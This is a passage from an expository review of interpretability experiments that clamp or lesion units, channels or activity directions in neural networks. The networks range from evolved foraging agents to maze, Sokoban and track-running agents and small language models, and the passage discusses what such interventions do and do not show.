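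One of their tests used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model containing 256 blocks called *experts*, of which it uses 64 for each word or word fragment. The researchers treated each expert as a single player. The network is large compared with evolved controllers, but the game has only about six times as many players as the one for the biggest forager. Each expert contains many units, and the expert's value does not show which of them matter.

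### What a score leaves out

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose one unit in a forager keeps the left-turn motor switched on and another does the same for the right-turn motor. The agent scores 0.4 with both units intact, because the motors cancel each other out, and also with both lesioned. With only one intact, it turns on the spot and scores 0.

Restoring whichever of these units comes first lowers performance by 0.4, and restoring the other raises it by 0.4, so each has a Shapley value of 0. Single lesions would have shown that losing either unit ruins the agent. The performance prediction algorithm cannot describe this case either, because no rising function of the two contributions can be high when neither or both units are intact but low when only one is. The problem does show up in the interaction between the units, which is +0.8. Before dismissing a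 unit with a value near zero, the experimenter should look at how its credits vary across the orders of restoration, which requires no extra trials.

The averages also include many networks that barely work. A unit is equally likely to take any position in a random order, so on average half of the other units are still lesioned when it is restored. Some of its credit may therefore reflect conditions that never occur in a living agent. The credits from late positions in each order are more relevant than the overall value for understanding what a unit does in an almost intact network.

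A high score does not show that a unit is a command neuron, and neither does a large fall in fitness after a single clamp, because the agent may just need the unit for eating. Both methods also compare a lesioned unit with a normal one, so they don't test whether holding a unit active is enough to produce a mode.

Changing the measure of performance helps. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest breaking a behaviour into components and calculating the contributions to each one. For a forager, these could be the time to reach the food zone and the time to return to it. Silencing the S-type agent's command neuron lengthened the first and shortened the second, so its contributions to the two times should have opposite signs. The contributions of a unit needed only for walking would probably shorten both. However, a heavily lesioned agent may never reach the zone and so have no return time, and the experimenter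 has to decide how to count such lives.

Neither method explains how the network produces the behaviour. Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a Shapley value shows how much an element contributes, not what it computes. In the Space Invaders network, the values only singled out the self-connection and the harmful input. The researchers still had to follow the wiring and record the units' activity while the agent played to find out that one restrained the effect of the other.

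## Clamping in larger networks trained by gradient descent

The foraging controllers had at most 50 units, nearly all of them binary, and an evolutionary program found their weights. Most neural networks in use today have many more units, whose activity is graded. Their weights come from *gradient descent*, which repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error or reward, then adjusts all the weights at once.

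Researchers have also used clamping to redirect agents controlled by larger networks trained by gradient descent. But they usually clamp a group of units, or a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the agent rarely switches cleanly between two modes. Their experiments do not compare evolved and gradient-trained networks of the same size on the same task, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the training method, the number of units or the graded activity.

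### Sending a robot to a chosen target

*Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019) describes a simulated two-wheeled robot trained to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order. Its sensors gave the distance and angle to each target, but no signal indicated which one came next, so the network had to keep track of its place in the sequence. Robots trained with the paper's method, ReMASTER, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on average.

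The network had two levels. The lower level, with 100 units, received the sensor readings and drove the wheels. The upper level, with 50 units, was connected only to the lower one. Each unit had an internal state $u$ that changed according to

$$u(t) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)u(t-1) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,(\text{weighted input} + \text{bias})$$

with $\tau = 2$ in the lower level and $\tau = 8$ in the upper one. A lower unit therefore replaces half of its state at every step, and an upper unit only an eighth. After ten steps, an upper unit still has 26 per cent of its original state and a lower unit 0.1 per cent, so the upper level is better suited to remembering the current target.

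The researchers then changed the order of the targets twice and let the robots relearn the task. They picked one trained robot at random and averaged the state of its upper level at the midpoint of its journeys to each of the three targets. When they held the upper level at one of these averages, the robot headed for the corresponding target wherever it started. This is a mean clamp, but the average covers a single situation rather than the agent's whole life. For an idealised binary command neuron, the average during exploration is 1, so this method would be the same as the ordinary active clamp.

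Holding the lower level constant produced only a constant, noisy movement. This is expected, because the lower level sets the wheel speeds directly and cannot respond to the sensors when it is held constant. A separate run gives better evidence for a division of labour. Han and colleagues froze the lower level's weights before the last change of order, and the robots still learned the new sequence by changing only the upper level.

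The researchers designed the slow upper level, whereas the foragers' command neuron evolved without anyone building in a switch. The researchers also clamped all 50 upper units together, so the experiment does not show whether clamping one or two would have been enough.

### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, which looks like two behavioural modes. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether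 the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been 71.4 per cent accurate.

The network has 128 *channels* midway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of units laid out like a map of the maze. By inspecting their activity, the researchers found eleven channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity of these channels with activity from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the point of divergence changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the position of the cheese.

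Next they held a single unit, one of 32,768 at this stage of the network, at +5.5. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to this unit. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the probability $p_i$ of each correct move on the direct path to the target and took the geometric mean:

$$P = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Mini and colleagues averaged $P$ over all reachable squares in mazes of 13 by 13, and found that it was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. On a path of ten equally likely moves, this difference doubles the chance of following the whole path, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing all eleven channels, so they conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

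One unit out of tens of thousands can thus redirect the agent, but it is not a command neuron. Clamping it has much the same effect as a false sensor reading of cheese somewhere in the maze. The agent sometimes ignored that location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Whatever determines whether the agent pursues the cheese or the corner is probably elsewhere in the network.

The researchers also tried to influence that choice directly. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and subtracted the difference from its activity in later runs. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely. A similar pattern for the top-right corner drew the agent there when added but did not keep it away when subtracted. Unlike the foragers' command neuron, neither pattern influenced behaviour in both directions.

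### Changing a plan in Sokoban

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has 96 channels, again laid out like the board. The researchers inspected every channel and labelled 59 of them *path channels*, because their activity at a square shows which way a box or the agent will later move from there.

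To test the labels, they took 10,000 moves, changed the activity of one group of channels, and counted how often the agent made a different move that they had chosen:

| Channels changed | What they represent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | The next move, repeated across the board | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box movement | The boxes' future paths | 86.3% |
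| Agent movement | The agent's future path | 53.2% |

The channels closest to the output score highest, but changing them is much like clamping a motor, so a high score does not show that a channel takes part in planning. The agent-movement channels score lowest partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push a box.

A second experiment tests planning more directly. At each step, the researchers set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current observation. This removes the channel's memory but keeps its response to the present. The nearest equivalent in a forager is cutting the command neuron's connection to itself. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Group size does not explain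 the difference, because erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. The plan depends on dozens of channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues report similar channels in four other separately trained networks.

### Clamping a direction of joint activity

In these networks the researchers could identify channels with a recognisable role. But in many recurrent networks, individual units respond to a mixture of things, so an experimenter may learn more by clamping a pattern of activity across all the units. Ian Hawes and Matthew Nolan did this in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (September 2026).

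The agent moves along a track and earns a reward by stopping in a zone near the middle. At each step it can stop or go, and its speed varies at random. On half of the trials, a cue signal switches on in the reward zone. On the other, *uncued* trials, the network has to estimate its location by adding up its speed over time. The main example network has 512 units, whose activity can take any value from zero upwards.

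#### How the clamp works

The activity of 512 units at one moment is a list of 512 numbers. *Principal component analysis* looks for directions in which this list varies most. The first component is the weighted combination of units that varies most over time, the second is the one that varies most after removing the first, and so on. To clamp a component, the program changes all the units together so that this combination takes a chosen value while all the other components stay the same. If $h$ is the list of activities, $\bar h$ its average, $v$ the component's weights (scaled to length 1) and $c$ the chosen value, the new activity is

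$$h' = h + \big(c - v\cdot(h - \bar h)\big)\,v$$

Suppose a made-up network has two units, each with an average activity of 2, and a component with weights 0.6 and 0.8. If the units are now at 3 and 1, they differ from their averages by 1 and −1, so the component's value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. Clamping it at 1 means adding 1.2 times the weights to the units' activities, which moves them to 3.72 and 1.96.

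An ordinary clamp on one unit is the special case in which that unit has a weight of 1 and every other unit has a weight of 0. Clamping a component at 0 is equivalent to a mean clamp, because the formula measures activity relative to its average.

#### Stopping everywhere or nowhere

In the trained network, the first two components trace a loop that corresponds to positions on the track. Hawes and Nolan held both components at their normal values for each of 100 places in turn. The agent stopped all along the track when the values came from a place in the reward zone or just before it, but did not stop anywhere when they came from a place far from the zone.

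In trials with a cue, the agent stopped in response to it only if the clamped values belonged to a place near the reward, so the cue did not fully override the agent's internal estimate of location.

These results are hard to explain as general damage, because clamping the same two components had opposite effects depending on the value. However, the other components continue to follow the agent's real position during the clamp, so the components can take combinations of values that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues described this problem for pairs of units.

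#### A small component with a large effect

The researchers then clamped the components at zero, one at a time. The first, second and fourth were necessary for good performance. The third, which carries information about speed, seemed to matter only at speeds unlike those in training. Clamping the fifth made the simulation fail, so there is no result for it.

The sixth component accounts for 4.1 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, yet clamping it reduced performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. The researchers could still read the agent's location from the other components, so the clamp must have disrupted some step between estimating the location and stopping. They also checked whether the clamp had pushed the network into an abnormal state, but the overall pattern of activity stayed on its usual loop and individual units stayed within their usual ranges. By comparison,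 multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far from normal and reduced the reward to 12.8 per cent.

A component that varies little can still have a large effect, because the effect also depends on how strongly later units respond to it. Suppose component A has a standard deviation of 5 and connects to the stopping unit with a weight of 0.1, while component B has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. A has 25 times the variance of B, but B changes the stopping unit's input twice as much.

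#### A few influential units

In the same paper, the researchers also silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. Some units shifted it much more than others, even when their activity looked similar or they contributed equally to the leading components. The researchers then multiplied the output of the eight most influential units, 1.6 per cent of the network, by various factors, which moved the agent's stopping place predictably. When they instead selected units by their contribution to a component, they needed larger groups to get a comparable effect.

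This result only partly supports a single-unit account. The estimate of location is spread over many units, and most units contribute to several components, so a search for one unit that holds the location would fail. But a few units have the most influence, and an experimenter who looked only at the whole population would miss them.

Researchers who study the whole population often describe a network by its first few components and treat the rest as noise. Here, that would describe how the network represents location well, but it would explain poorly how the agent stops, because it would leave out the sixth component. Ranking units or directions by how much their activity varies is therefore no substitute for clamping them.

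#### Parts that matter only in new conditions

Hawes and Nolan also split the table of recurrent weights into simple patterns, or *modes*, which add up to the full table and can be ranked by strength. With only the five strongest modes, the agent earned more than 75 per cent of the reward at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99 per cent. At half the usual speed, even a network with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials.

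The weak modes correct errors. When the speed changes for one step, the network's estimate of its location becomes too high or too low, and the full network corrects the error in the next step. When the researchers kept only the two strongest modes for that next step, the error remained.

Clamping such a part only under familiar conditions could therefore make it look useless. The researchers found the same kind of correction in agents that navigated a two-dimensional maze. They also trained 162 networks on the track, with different designs and starting weights. Clamping individual components had similar effects across the 92 networks that learned the task.

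### Neurons that trigger a change of state

The "kick neurons" described in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) come closer to a switch made of a few units. The network receives random noise and learns to imitate a *hidden Markov model*, rather than to control an agent. A hidden Markov model is a process that jumps at random between hidden states, each of which tends to produce different symbols. The simplest version has two states, with a 5 per cent chance of changing state at each step.

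The researchers examined a network of 150 units trained on this version. Its activity stays in one region while it produces mostly one symbol, then moves quickly to another region and produces mostly the other. Two groups of three "kick neurons" trigger the moves, one group for each direction. The neurons in a group excite one another and inhibit the other group. They are silent while the activity stays in a region and switch on as it begins to move. Larger populations, made up of about 70 neurons, accumulate the random input and push the kick neurons over their threshold.

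Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current region. Doubling their activity made it overshoot the other region. When the researchers manipulated control neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations, the network kept switching normally. In each comparison, the intact and altered networks started from the same state and received the same noise for 60 steps. Matching the noise is important because a process with a 5 per cent chance of switching per step would go 60 steps without switching in about one run in 22, even with no intervention.

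Kick neurons are silent in both states and active only during the change between them. This makes them more like the crayfish's giant fibres than like a forager's command neuron, whose activity indicates the current mode.

Kick neurons and command neurons are easy to confuse in a screen that only silences units. If an experimenter silenced the three kick neurons that move the network from state A to state B, the network could still return from B to A but would then stay there permanently, just as a forager grazes permanently when its command neuron is silenced. Activating the neurons briefly should distinguish the two kinds. After the experimenter releases the clamp, an S-type forager's command neuron stays on for as long as the agent explores, whereas a kick neuron should fall silent while the network remains in its new state.

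Torre and colleagues' network resembles the S-type forager more closely in what triggered the change, which was fluctuating input in both. The forager's unit then kept itself on, whereas in their network the larger populations appear to maintain each state.

### Transplanting a memory

Sometimes the experimenter needs to set a network's state only once. Li, Wu and colleagues did this in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (February 2026), using agents that repeatedly solve the same maze. The agent sees only the nine cells around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its network's activity, or *hidden state*, so it can use what it found earlier. It typically explores for about 250 steps before settling on a good route. Its hidden state then repeats the same loop on every run.

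The researchers copied the hidden state from an agent that had settled and gave it to the agent at the start of an episode. It now typically settled after about 50 steps. They then used a statistical method to find directions in the hidden state that vary with the shape of the agent's route, and randomised different parts of the copied state:

| Hidden state at the start | Typical time to settle |
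|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete copy | About 50 steps |
| Copy with only the route-related directions intact | About 50 steps |
| Copy with only the route-related directions randomised | About 250 steps |

The third row is a control for the fourth. Randomising most of the hidden state did no harm as long as the route-related directions remained, so noise alone does not explain the loss in the fourth row. The memory of the route occupies a small set of directions in the hidden state rather than a set of units.

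However, Li and colleagues trained the maze agent with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and move towards those that score well, so this experiment is not evidence about gradient descent. They found similar loops, and a similar match between hidden states and routes, in gradient-trained agents that played video games, but they did the transplant only in the maze.

When the researchers briefly disturbed the hidden state, it usually returned to its loop, although this could take much longer in two games with many moving opponents or objects. A short clamp may therefore have no lasting effect even if the clamped units matter. An experimenter who sees no effect should hold the clamp for longer before concluding that the units don't matter.

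### Twelve units that change an answer

Language models are the largest networks in which researchers have clamped individual units. In an essay by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from a model with 32 billion parameters changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, whether other neurons could have the same effect, and whether the group also affects the answers to other questions. In his first experiment, he had found units with a large but nearly constant influence, so for his second he chose questions for which a specific wrong answer would be informative.

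The questions require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, the *bridge*, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 questions of this kind. For each of three small models, he kept the 10 or 11 that the model answered correctly with a sufficient margin. For each question he selected twelve units and set their activity to the values from a run in which the model answered only the first step, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". He counted the answer as flipped if the model then ranked the bridge above the correct answer. Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so he tested them all.

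| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the 12 selected units | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random units | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips an answer (median) | 1 to 6 units (4) | 1 to 8 units (2) | 1 to 7 units (2) |
| Flipped questions with disjoint subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
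| Fall in the margin on the group's own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Fall in the margin on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

(The margin is now the correct answer's lead over the bridge, so a fall of more than 100 per cent flips the answer.)

The models' written answers also changed, beginning with the bridge for 9, 9 and 8 of the questions. But copying activity from a different two-step question, unrelated to the bridge, also lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the units represent only the bridge.

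#### Why the group is not unique

Two subsets are disjoint if they share no units. When each flips the answer, neither can be the only cause, and an experimenter who found only one would have an incomplete account. This looks like the redundancy in the earlier made-up switches.

Some of it, though, may be simple arithmetic. Suppose each of twelve units lowers the margin by 0.5 and the effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five units flip the answer, so many pairs of these subsets are disjoint. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine units, and any two sets of nine out of twelve share at least six. Each unit has the same effect in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

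The results fit this explanation fairly well. The units' effects were close to additive, although groups usually had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' effects. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 had disjoint subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions. Anyone who reports that a group of units is necessary or unique should at least report how close the answer already was to flipping.

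The search also covered only subsets of the twelve selected units. Yavuz chose these units largely for their individual effects, so other groups in the same model might also work, including groups containing units that have no effect on their own.

### Changing an answer and switching a behaviour

Clamping a forager's command neuron determines whether the agent explores or grazes for as long as the clamp lasts, from any starting cell and in arenas the agent has never seen. Yavuz's intervention, by contrast, acts only at the end of the prompt and changes one answer. The same units had almost the same pattern of effects on a rephrased version of the question, but little effect on questions about other subjects.

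A language model could have something closer to a command neuron. The models' typical mistake on two-step questions was to give the bridge, so they already sometimes stop after the first step. A group of units that produced this mistake on any two-step question would select between two ways of answering. The transfer test was suited to detecting such a group, since the copied activity came from each new question's own first step, but the groups mostly failed it. Such a group could still exist, because Yavuz selected each group for its effect on only one question. A search for units with a large average effect over many questions, tested on new ones, would be more likely to find it.

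The experiments on agents differ in the same way. The test of the Sokoban network's channels counted changes to single moves, which is closer to changing an answer than to switching a mode. Holding the first two components in the track-running agent consistently stopped it along the whole track, but the trained agent does not normally stop everywhere. Han and colleagues' robot is the most similar to the foragers, because each clamp produced a complete and normal behaviour, driving to a target, from different starting positions. Its network is also the only one of these designed with a separate, slower level that could hold a goal.
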